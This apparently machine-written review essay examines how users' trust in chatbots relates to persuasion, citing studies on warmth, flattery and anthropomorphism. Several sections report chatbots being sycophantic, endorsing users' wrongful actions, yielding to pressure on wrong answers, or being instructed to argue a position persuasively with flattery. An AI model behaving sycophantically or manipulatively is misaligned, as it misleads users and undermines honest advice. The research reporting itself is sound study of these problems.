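# How Trust in Chatbots Affects Users' Openness to Persuasion

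## What trust, persuasion and reliance mean, and how they are thought to be linked

Chatbots are computer programs that converse with people in ordinary language. People ask them which laptop to buy or whether a doctor's advice sounds right, and often follow the answer. Researchers in psychology, communication and computer science study why users come to trust a chatbot and whether that trust makes them easier to persuade.

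*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about Harborview, an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. A group of experts wanted a budget to cover the project's risks, at the expense of other public services, and participants decided whether to approve it. They then put questions to an assistant running on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4, which the researchers had instructed to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks. For about half of the participants, the assistant was also friendly, praising their questions and adding emojis. Of the 291 people who had first approved the budget, 166 rejected it after the chat.

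The scenario had no right answer, so switching was not a mistake in itself. The many people who switched may have done so for different reasons. Some may have trusted the assistant. Others may have thought little of it but found its arguments sound. Still others, with no stake in an imaginary city, may have gone along with whatever came last. All of them would have given the same answer, so researchers need terms that distinguish these cases to find out whether trust played a role.

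### What trust is

Many studies of chatbots use a definition of trust from research on autopilots and other automated systems. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions can be met when someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, since they may be unable to check the answer and could be harmed by believing it. Trust hardly matters when someone asks for a rhyme, because they have nothing to lose.

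An older definition, from workplace research, puts trust one step closer to action. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, call it the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor it. Lee and See reconcile the two definitions with a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In that sequence, trust is an attitude, willingness is an intention and reliance is a behaviour.

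The attitude definition is safer for studying persuasion. If trust meant willingness to act on a chatbot's advice, the claim that trust leads people to act on its advice would be close to true by definition, and no experiment could test it. The workplace definition is still useful in one respect, because Mayer and colleagues wrote it for relationships with a party who seems to act of its own will. Whether a chatbot meets that condition depends on how the user sees it, which is one reason to expect that how human the chatbot seems might matter.

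Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three beliefs about the other party. Ability, usually called competence in chatbot research, means having the skills for a particular domain. Benevolence means wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster accepts, such as honesty. A shopping chatbot might have information on every laptop on the market and state every specification truthfully, yet list first the models that earn its owner a commission. A user who knew this could sensibly believe the specifications and ignore the ranking. *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research* (Edwards and Sanoubari, 2019) points out that distrust also has different grounds, since one person may distrust a machine because it seems faulty and another because it seems intended to deceive, and a designer would have to address the two complaints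 differently.

Many studies distinguish two kinds of trust. Competent trust, which much of the literature calls cognitive trust, is the belief that the chatbot is able and well informed. Emotional trust is feeling secure and comfortable about depending on it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) links competent trust to a rational evaluation of the assistant and emotional trust to emotional ties with it. A nervous flyer who knows the accident statistics has competent trust in the aircraft but lacks emotional trust.

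The distinction between cognitive and emotional trust seems to matter for what people do. Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, studied online agents that recommend products. When customers considered letting the agent choose for them, cognitive trust influenced their intention only through emotional trust. When they considered using the agent to help them decide, cognitive trust also influenced their intention directly. For her earlier doctoral thesis, *The impact of internalization and familiarity on trust and adoption* (2003), Komiak also had 49 people think aloud while using such an agent, and found that thought and feeling combine differently in distrust than in trust. A low trust score may therefore be a poor measure of active distrust.

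The labels on trust questionnaires can be misleading. Yazan and colleagues measured "competent trust" with three statements, which said that the assistant gives unbiased information, is honest, and has integrity. None was about how much the assistant knows. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on programmers, treats integrity as part of the emotional side of trust. Two studies can therefore report opposite results for "cognitive" or "competent" trust without contradicting each other, because they may have asked about different beliefs.

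### Persuasion, reliance and mere use

Persuasion is a change in a person's attitude or belief that a communication causes. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, reserve the word for influence that a person could in principle resist, which excludes threats. Their definition includes both rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases in people's thinking or misrepresents the facts. A measure of persuasion alone therefore cannot show whether a user who changed her mind after a chat was persuaded rationally or manipulated.

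Reliance means following the chatbot's advice in a decision, whatever the user's attitude. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion as a fall in participants' confidence in the experts, rated from 0 to 100, and reliance as a switch from approving the budget to rejecting it. Susceptibility is how far a given persuasive attempt moves a given user's attitude or decision.

Everyday cases show how far these can separate:

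- Trust alone: a man believes that his bank's chatbot is accurate and on his side, but he has never had a reason to ask it anything.
- Persuasion alone: a woman who thinks chatbots unreliable reads a chatbot's argument about rent control that a friend has forwarded. She finds the argument convincing and changes her view, though she has no decision to make about it.
- Reliance without trust or persuasion: a traveller with two minutes to book a room takes the hotel that the chatbot lists first. He doubts that it is the best one and has no time to look further.
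- Mere use: a student has a chatbot turn a shopping list into a limerick.

Research on other relationships gives similar cases. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague she does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. In the flood experiment, participants who reported more familiarity with AI tended to rely on the assistant more but reported less competent trust in it. Heavy use of a chatbot therefore does not prove that its users trust it, as a company might claim, or that they are gullible, as a critic might, because heavy use has several possible causes.

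### Why trust might make people easier to persuade

The idea that a trusted source persuades more is much older than chatbots. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students booklets of short articles on disputed topics, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students read the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others read the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading and again straight after.

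Opinion moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases under the trusted names and 6.6% under the distrusted names. The two groups answered 84.0% and 81.5% of questions correctly on a quiz about the facts, so the source hardly affected what they learned. The gap in opinion change was widest for the submarine, and on the future of cinemas the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive. The gap also faded over the following month, as readers came to separate what they had read from its source. Because Oppenheimer differed from *Pravda* in expertise as well as in apparent honesty, the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered.

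The elaboration likelihood model, set out by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in 1986, describes when the source of a message should matter. People who are motivated and able to think a message through take the central route. They weigh the arguments, and the attitudes they form tend to last. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as whether they like the source, and the resulting attitudes fade sooner. Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion at First Sight?*, expected participants in their experiment to take the peripheral route. A friendly assistant suggested a recipe every weekday for three weeks, and on three of those days it recommended a particular brand of lemonade to go with the meal, a product few people think hard about. By the model's reasoning, trust should increase persuasion most when the user has little at stake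 or little knowledge. Yazan and colleagues allow trust a role on both routes, which seems plausible because even a careful reader has to take some of a chatbot's statements on trust.

Both of these theories grew out of research on human sources. They extend to chatbots through findings that people respond to machines with habits they learned from dealing with one another, which researchers call "computers are social actors". Lee and See cite work by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to users with dominant personalities, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. Users tended to prefer the program whose manner resembled their own, much as people do with acquaintances.

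If people judge chatbots as they judge each other, they probably judge them mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can carry out their intentions). These are the two main dimensions of social judgement in the stereotype content model, from the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues, and they correspond roughly to Mayer and colleagues' benevolence and ability. It is less clear how one affects the other. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) describes a halo effect, in which a user who notices one good trait, such as fluency, assumes others. In the stereotype content model, however, people can seem warm but incompetent, and others are less inclined to defer to them. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) includes both expectations. It notes that human-like design may lower an AI adviser's perceived competence, but hypothesises that such design will raise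 cognitive trust.

The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, offers a reason why people might resist persuasion. People learn over their lives how advertisers and salespeople work, and once they notice an attempt to persuade them, they discount the message. Hovland and Weiss mention an early example from research on an Army film, in which viewers who thought the film was propaganda changed their opinions less than viewers who thought it was meant to inform. Ischen and colleagues use the model to argue that trust helps persuasion, since a user who trusts the assistant looks less critically for a motive. Yazan and colleagues instead use it to suggest that praise and personal references may themselves have made users suspect a motive. Praise such as "Great question!" could make some users easier to persuade and others more suspicious.

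### The common account as a chain of premises

These theories together support an account that is common in research and in everyday talk about chatbots. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* gives a version of it, in which users trust a chatbot because of its conversational form and not only because it has proved competent. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cues shape perceptions. Features of the chatbot and its messages, such as a name, a greeting or a confident tone, lead users to see it as pleasant, human-like, knowledgeable or useful. An experiment would count against this premise if it added the cue for a random half of users and their perceptions stayed the same.
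2. The perceptions raise trust. This premise fails for a given perception if users come to see the chatbot as, say, more human-like and trust it no more than before, or trust it less.
3. Trust raises susceptibility. To refute this, researchers would have to raise or lower users' trust while the chatbot's messages stayed the same, and find that opinions and decisions moved equally far.
4. Therefore chatbots that seem pleasant, human-like, knowledgeable or useful persuade more. The conclusion is wrong wherever a chatbot with such a quality persuades no better than one without it.

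The premises generalise across four perceptions, two kinds of trust, and susceptibility that may concern an opinion or a decision. A result for one combination, such as warmth, emotional trust and political opinion, does not settle the others. A null result is also informative only if the study was large enough to detect an effect. Yazan and colleagues estimate that their sample had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of friendliness on persuasion only if friendliness moved confidence in the experts by at least roughly 9.5 points out of 100, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

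The conclusion could be true even if the third premise is false, because chatbots that seem knowledgeable might persuade people through better arguments. It could also be false when all three premises are true, if a cue that raises trust also raises suspicion and the two effects cancel out. Simply comparing how much two chatbots persuade people does not distinguish these possibilities, which is why so many studies in this field use mediation analysis.

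### How researchers test the chain

Mediation is a pattern in which one thing affects another by changing a third. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot's friendly greeting raises users' trust by 0.3 units, and each unit of trust raises persuasion by 0.2. The greeting then raises persuasion by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 through trust, which researchers call the indirect effect. Any other effect the greeting has on persuasion is its direct effect. If the greeting also makes users wary and so has a direct effect of −0.06, the total effect is zero, and friendly chatbots persuade no better even though the greeting increased persuasion through trust. If the greeting doesn't change trust, the indirect effect is zero, however strongly trust affects persuasion.

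Researchers in such studies usually report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. This lets them compare results from different questionnaires. A standardised coefficient of 0.2 between trust and persuasion means that people who score one standard deviation higher on trust score, on average, 0.2 standard deviations higher on persuasion, when the other variables in the analysis are equal. In the flood experiment, the change in confidence had a standard deviation of about 24 points on the 100-point scale, so a coefficient of 0.2 would amount to nearly 5 points and an indirect effect of 0.06 to about 1.4. Yazan and colleagues found indirect effects on persuasion of less than one point each for friendliness and for references to the user's background.

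A sizeable indirect effect would not have settled the matter either, because Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after participants had made their second decision. They acknowledge that their results therefore cannot establish trust as the mechanism. Suppose, in another invented example, that trust has no influence on anyone's opinion. A chatbot presents its case to 100 people in a plain layout and convinces 50 of them. It presents the same case to another 100 in a clearer layout and convinces 60. Afterwards everyone who changed their mind gives the chatbot 5.5 out of 7 for trust, because it now seems to have been right, and everyone else gives it 4.5. Average trust is 5.0 for the plain layout and 5.1 for the clear one. A mediation analysis of these figures would find that the clear layout raised trust, that trust was associated with persuasion, and that trust accounted for all ten of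 the extra people convinced, even though persuasion had produced the trust.

Asking about trust before the persuasive attempt removes that problem, but some people may still be both more trusting and easier to persuade for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. In the flood experiment, frequent chatbot users and people with agreeable or conscientious personalities reported more trust. Researchers can adjust for traits like these only if they have measured them.

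A stronger design varies trust by random assignment and keeps the message the same, as Hovland and Weiss did by changing the authors' names. But Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warn that experiments on mediation have problems of their own. For instance, a famous name may raise trust and also make people read more closely, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of trust. Researchers can also follow the same people over time. Ischen and colleagues measured trust in the assistant and attitudes to the lemonade on three occasions, so they could check whether trust rose before liking for the brand did.

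## Perceived pleasantness: warmth, enjoyment and flattery

Perceived pleasantness is how agreeable a user finds the chatbot and the conversation. It covers warmth, enjoyment and flattery, which often occur together. A chatbot seems warm when it seems to wish the user well, for instance by asking how yesterday's job interview went. Enjoyment is how much the user likes the conversation, and a trivia game can be enjoyable without any warmth. Flattery means telling users what they want to hear about themselves or their opinions. Language model researchers call excessive praise and agreement sycophancy.

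Praise and agreement can occur separately. A chatbot might endorse a hopeless business plan in flat, formal language, or praise the plan's ambition and then explain why it will lose money. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) scores agreement and flattery separately, and reports that both rose in every task when researchers made chatbots more sycophantic. Experiments often mix these qualities. Yazan and colleagues combined praise with emojis in the flood experiment, so their results cannot show the separate effect of each.

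### Why a pleasant chatbot might seem trustworthy

Warmth could raise trust by serving as evidence of goodwill, which Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. This inference is often reasonable between people, because someone who stays kind and attentive through a long conversation usually cares at least a little how it turns out. It is much weaker for a chatbot, because a developer can produce the same tone with a line of instructions, even in a shopping assistant that steers customers towards the most expensive laptop.

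Enjoyment could make users less inclined to check, even if they infer nothing about the chatbot's intentions. Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas, interviewed for KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, points out that users can hardly assess the technology behind an assistant. They therefore go by how it makes them feel, and those who feel comfortable weigh the risks less deliberately.

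Agreement could make a chatbot look competent. Suppose a user is 90% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). A good chatbot should agree with her in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, and a mediocre one in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. If it agrees, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.58), or about 59%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.42) = 30%.

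Her reasoning is sound as long as the chatbot reached its answer independently of hers. If it would have agreed with whatever she said, its agreement gives her no information and she should stay at 50%. A user who doesn't know that a chatbot is sycophantic can therefore overrate it without making a logical error.

### Enjoyment

An early experiment on enjoyment used a chatbot with a fixed series of questions. Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Here to Assist You Today*, had 242 people in the Netherlands look for health insurance. Some chatted with an assistant called Sam, and others filled in a form on a website. Both versions included the same questions, such as whether the person had been with several sexual partners in the past six months, and both recommended the same invented insurer, ZorgPlus.

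Participants enjoyed the chatbot more than the website, by 0.70 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for their greater familiarity with websites. Each extra point of enjoyment went with 0.16 points more willingness to follow the recommendation, so the chatbot's indirect effect through enjoyment was about 0.11 points. The researchers had also expected the chatbot to persuade people by seeming more human-like. Participants who found either version more human-like were more willing to follow its advice, but participants overall found the chatbot no more human-like than the website.

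This effect is small, and the chatbot was not more persuasive overall. The indirect effects together favoured the chatbot by 0.22 points, while the remaining direct effect favoured the website by 0.18 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined, they gave the chatbot a negligible advantage of 0.04 points. Ischen and colleagues also asked participants about trust but left the answers out of their analysis. Their experiment therefore links enjoyment to persuasion but does not establish whether trust contributed.

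Chen's 2026 analysis of survey answers from 277 users of AI voice assistants suggests that enjoyment may at least make people less wary. Those who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and had less intention of giving it up. Human-likeness had no direct link with perceived risk. Perceived risk also fell more steeply at higher levels of comfort.

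Because this was a survey, causation could run the other way, with people enjoying a smart speaker less because they worry that it is listening to their family. Perceived security risk is also narrower than distrust, since a user can feel relaxed about the microphone and still doubt what the assistant says about vaccines. The results fit the idea that enjoyment lowers scrutiny, but testing it would take an experiment that varies enjoyment and measures how much people check what the assistant says.

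### Agreement

The evidence that agreement affects trust is stronger, because researchers have randomly varied whether the chatbot agrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

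People whose chatbot took their side trusted it more. On the questionnaire's 0-to-7 scales, they rated it 0.43 points (about 8%) higher on performance trust, which is close to trust in its competence, and 0.45 points (about 9%) higher on moral trust, which covers integrity and goodwill. They were also more convinced afterwards that they had been in the right, by about one point out of seven.

Participants seem to have mistaken the chatbot's agreement for good judgement. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues measured performance trust by asking whether the chatbot was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, none of which concerns kindness. When participants described the chatbot in their own words, those who used the sycophantic version mentioned its objectivity about as often as those who used the disapproving one.

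However, Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, so the difference could arise because endorsement raised trust, because disapproval lowered it, or both. They did not include a neutral version because they found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each used one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to discuss topics such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one was instructed to judge claims on their merits and disagree when appropriate. Participants rated the objective version as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions' trust ratings did not differ significantly from the ordinary version's.

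On this evidence, much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may be a penalty for disagreeing. That would match the worked example, in which the chatbot's credibility fell 20 points when it disagreed and rose only 9 when it agreed. However, with around 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest gain from extra sycophancy. The ordinary chatbot was also very agreeable, siding with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one standard test, against 54.8% for the objective version. Its users may already have been rating it more highly for agreeing with them.

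Disagreement can also annoy people. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either came to agree with them or kept presenting both sides. Those who heard both sides reported more reactance, the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel pushed (2.75, against 2.09 for the other group). By lowering reactance, agreement raised competent trust by an estimated 0.25 points, but its estimated effect on emotional trust by the same route was close to zero. This is curious, since less irritation might be expected to improve feelings about the chatbot before judgements of its expertise.

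### Whether praise gives the chatbot away

The persuasion knowledge model, however, suggests that praise may make users suspect an ulterior motive. If so, a developer who added flattery to win users over would reduce their trust.

Sun and Wang tested praise and agreement together. Besides varying whether the chatbot came round to the user's opinion, they varied whether it was complimentary ("That's an excellent point!") or neutral. Praise had some benefit, because it made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, and through that it raised emotional trust by an estimated 0.27 points and competent trust by 0.16. But the combination of praise and agreement did badly on authenticity, meaning how sincere the chatbot seemed. The average ratings, out of 7, were:

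| Chatbot's manner | Kept presenting both sides | Came round to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Users found the chatbot most sincere when it agreed with them in a neutral tone, and least sincere when it agreed and complimented them. One participant who received compliments compared the chatbot to a "yes man" and said "you tend not to take them seriously". A man whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral tone doubted that it did so because of its programming, and thought he had been making good points.

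The experiment's evidence is suggestive but weak. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot as barely more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81), which is odd for a difference that supposedly changed how they read everything else. The effect on trust is also estimated indirectly, through authenticity, since Sun and Wang do not report average trust for the four versions.

A second experiment, by Cheng and colleagues, supports the same conclusion, though. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a conflict and read a single chatbot reply, written in either a machine-like or a warm, casual style. Taking the user's side raised moral trust by 0.57 points less when the style was warm, a result of borderline statistical significance. Style alone had no significant effect on either kind of trust or on how much people felt they were in the right. A warm tone may therefore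 increase trust less than its popularity with developers suggests, at least within a single reply.

Users' own descriptions help explain which kinds of flattery backfire. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement. Trust was lower where people saw more obsequiousness (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and higher where they saw more excitement (0.24 and 0.25). Trust had almost no correlation with uncritical agreement. This need not contradict the experiments in which agreement raised trust, because users who are pleased by agreement will often think it is deserved and so not report it as uncritical.

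Some users notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and quotes one user who complains, "I can't trust its evaluation." Only about 1.29% of the discussions raised a problem of trust, but this figure doesn't measure how common such distrust is, because people who never noticed the flattery had no reason to join in.

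In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner above the chat that read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." They reported slightly less moral trust (by 0.18 standard deviations) and performance trust (by 0.11) than people who saw no banner. However, they felt just as understood, and the warning did not reliably make them less sure that they had been in the right.

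These participants mostly kept their trust, whereas in the worked example, a user who learned that the chatbot agrees with everybody would have disregarded its agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. They also cite research in which flattery continued to influence people who had recognised it as insincere.

The objection therefore applies to flattery that users notice and find excessive. It barely applies when a chatbot calmly tells users they are right, and they are least likely to notice this kind of sycophancy.

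### A charming assistant that is often wrong, and a curt one that is right

Pleasantness alone does not seem to produce competent trust, since people probably would not rely on a charming assistant that they knew was often wrong. Emotional trust could survive that knowledge. A user might tell the assistant about a bad day at work but look up the dose of a medicine somewhere else.

This depends on knowing about the errors, and warmth may make errors more common without making them easier to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues had a language model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies more warmly while keeping the content, then trained five models on the rewrites. On questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models gave wrong answers an average of 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The gap was 11 points when the user stated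 a false belief and 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad.

After the training, four of the five models did about as well as before on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Three models trained on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so retraining itself did not cause the loss of accuracy. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

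Ibrahim and colleagues tested models and did not measure whether people trusted the warm ones more. Their results suggest that a sad user who is wrong about something may get comfort and a false answer in the same message. If users take warmth as a reason for trust, that user may have little reason to doubt either.

The cold models show that a curt assistant can be accurate. The closest evidence on whether people would trust one comes from Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot. When the researchers repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer, the objective one was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Participants still trusted the objective chatbot less than the ordinary one and found it less respectful, although it was instructed to remain respectful.

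But these participants were discussing plastic bans and working hours, on which there was no correct answer to compare with the chatbot's. They therefore had no way to learn that the assistant that disagreed with them was the more reliable one. By contrast, a bookkeeper who has checked forty of an assistant's terse answers about sales tax and found them all correct has good grounds for competent trust, even if she doesn't find the assistant pleasant.

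If Komiak and Benbasat's finding about letting an agent decide applies here, a bookkeeper who trusts the curt assistant's competence but has no emotional trust in it may consult it every day and still file the tax return herself.

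## Anthropomorphism: seeing a chatbot as human-like

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. People do it mildly when they say a car hates cold mornings, and perhaps more seriously when they apologise to a chatbot for bothering it late at night. In the common account, human-like design makes people see a chatbot as human-like, which makes them trust it. Experiments support the first step better than the second, partly because "human-like" covers several different qualities.

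### The design and the user's inference

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) uses "human-likeness" for a chatbot's human-like cues and "anthropomorphism" for what a user infers from them. A developer controls only the cues. Everyone who opens an app sees the same name, photograph and chatty tone, but one person may feel that somebody is there while another feels they are using a search engine.

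Some users anthropomorphise a chatbot more than others do, partly because its human-like cues are only one of the causes. *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* describes a model in which people also anthropomorphise when they lack company or have trouble predicting what a machine will do. A lonely user might therefore see a chatbot as a companion even if its developer meant it to look like a machine.

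The effect of a human-like cue also depends on which other cues the chatbot has. According to *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, nonverbal cues, such as a pause before replying, made a chatbot seem less human when it had no other cues, but more human when it also had a human identity or a human way of writing.

The inference itself has several parts. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, used responses from 373 people to work out how to measure three kinds of perceived human-likeness in text-based chatbots:

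- Appearance is how human the chatbot looks, overall and in specific features.
- Capacity is what it seems able to do. This divides into feeling and desiring, communicating, choosing, and thinking.
- Personality is what it seems to be like, which divides into competence, warmth and morality.

If researchers only ask people how human-like a chatbot is, some will answer about its face and others about its manner. A delivery company's chatbot could seem kind despite having a cartoon robot for a face, while another could have a photograph of a smiling woman but answer every complaint with "Invalid input". Ischen, Wang and Smit therefore recommend combining the direct question with questions about the separate qualities.

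Counting competence as a human quality causes a problem for research on trust. Questionnaires that do this will tend to show a link between human-likeness and trust in a chatbot's competence, because they partly measure the same thing twice. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, for example, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) included a scale from "incompetent" to "competent" among their five questions on anthropomorphism, though they also analysed the questions separately.

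### Intelligence and experience

Psychologists usually find that people perceive minds along two dimensions. Intelligence, also called agency, covers reasoning, planning and knowing. Experience covers feelings and sensations. People see a chess computer as able to plan but not to suffer, and a newborn baby as the reverse. They associate consciousness, meaning subjective awareness, mostly with experience, although their ratings of it also rise somewhat with their ratings of intelligence.

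*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested which of the two is associated with taking a chatbot's advice. It analyzed data from 410 adults in the United States, collected in the summer of 2024. Each person did two tasks in random order.

In one task, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. These choices actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how accurate the advice was. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants' first answers 62.7%. The advice contradicted the first answer in 38.6% of cases, and participants switched in 58.3% of those. Since the advice was no better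 than their own judgement, their accuracy barely changed.

In the other task, participants rated ChatGPT on scales from 1 to 100. They first rated its capacity for conscious experience, and 43% chose the lowest possible rating. They then rated it on 20 mental states. The ten related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, received an average rating of 59, and the ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, received an average of 12.

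People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. Among those who attributed almost no feelings to it, each extra ten points of attributed intelligence was associated with switching to its advice about three percentage points more often. People who attributed more feelings to it took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased, but they did not test this explanation. The correlation between attributing consciousness to ChatGPT and taking its advice was −0.10, which is too weak to establish a negative relationship, but the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one.

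These are correlations, since the researchers did not vary how intelligent or conscious ChatGPT seemed. Someone who had found it accurate in the past might, for that reason, both rate its intelligence highly and take its advice. A capacity for emotion is also irrelevant to factual questions such as the population of Colombia, but Colombatto and colleagues point out that it might matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's manner had larger effects on personal topics than on objective ones.

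### What people say about trust and what they do

At the end, participants reported how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the quiz and in general. Those who attributed more consciousness to it reported more general trust in its advice (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take its advice more often.

One possible explanation is that a general question about trust measures several things at once. One person may report high trust because she expects ChatGPT to be accurate, and another because he likes it. If people who see ChatGPT as conscious mostly resemble the second person, they will report more trust without switching answers more often on a geography quiz. This is more likely than the explanation that answers to trust questions mean little, because the answers did predict behaviour here. The correlation with taking advice was 0.41 for general trust and 0.58 for trust on the quiz.

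The published correlations fit this explanation. They imply that among people who reported the same level of general trust, those who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT took its advice less often (a correlation of about −0.23).

The questionnaire alone would have shown that people who see a chatbot as conscious trust it more. Researchers who used only that measure might then have warned that such people will follow the chatbot's advice, which was not true for this task. Many studies are open to this mistake. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025 and found that 24 measured trust only by asking people about it.

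Answers about whether a chatbot is conscious need similar care. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that the same sentence can express different mental states, only some of which are beliefs. A man who tells his friends that his chatbot "is definitely alive in there" may be sincere, or he may be playing along.

### Making a chatbot more human-like in several countries

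To find out whether human-like design causes trust, researchers have to vary the design. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues did this with a working chatbot and an unusually wide range of people.

Researchers began by surveying 1,100 people in ten countries, who each chatted for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious on a five-point scale. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. The percentages for what people mentioned are rough because a language model sorted the answers, and the human coders who checked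 its work often disagreed with each other.

The 75% figure is hard to reconcile with Colombatto and colleagues' study, in which half of participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 6 or below out of 100. The samples came from different countries, but the wording of the questions probably matters too. Colombatto and colleagues asked specifically about conscious experience, whereas people who have just had a pleasant chat about cooking may tick "conscious" to mean that the chatbot seemed alert.

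In the main experiment, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each used one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied two sets of cues. The design cues were a human name and icon, informal language with emojis, and replies that varied in speed and length. The sociability cues were warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. One version had both sets, one had neither, and the other two had one each.

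The version with both scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on the five-point scale than the version with neither. The paper's abstract describes this increase as reliable across all the countries, but in the results for each country it was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Egypt, India or Japan.

The researchers measured trust with a game and a questionnaire, and overall it did not rise on either. In the game, each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send some to the chatbot. The amount sent was tripled, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. Participants sent almost the same amount to the most and the least human-like versions, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. People did send more messages to the more human-like version, so the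 cues had some effect on behaviour.

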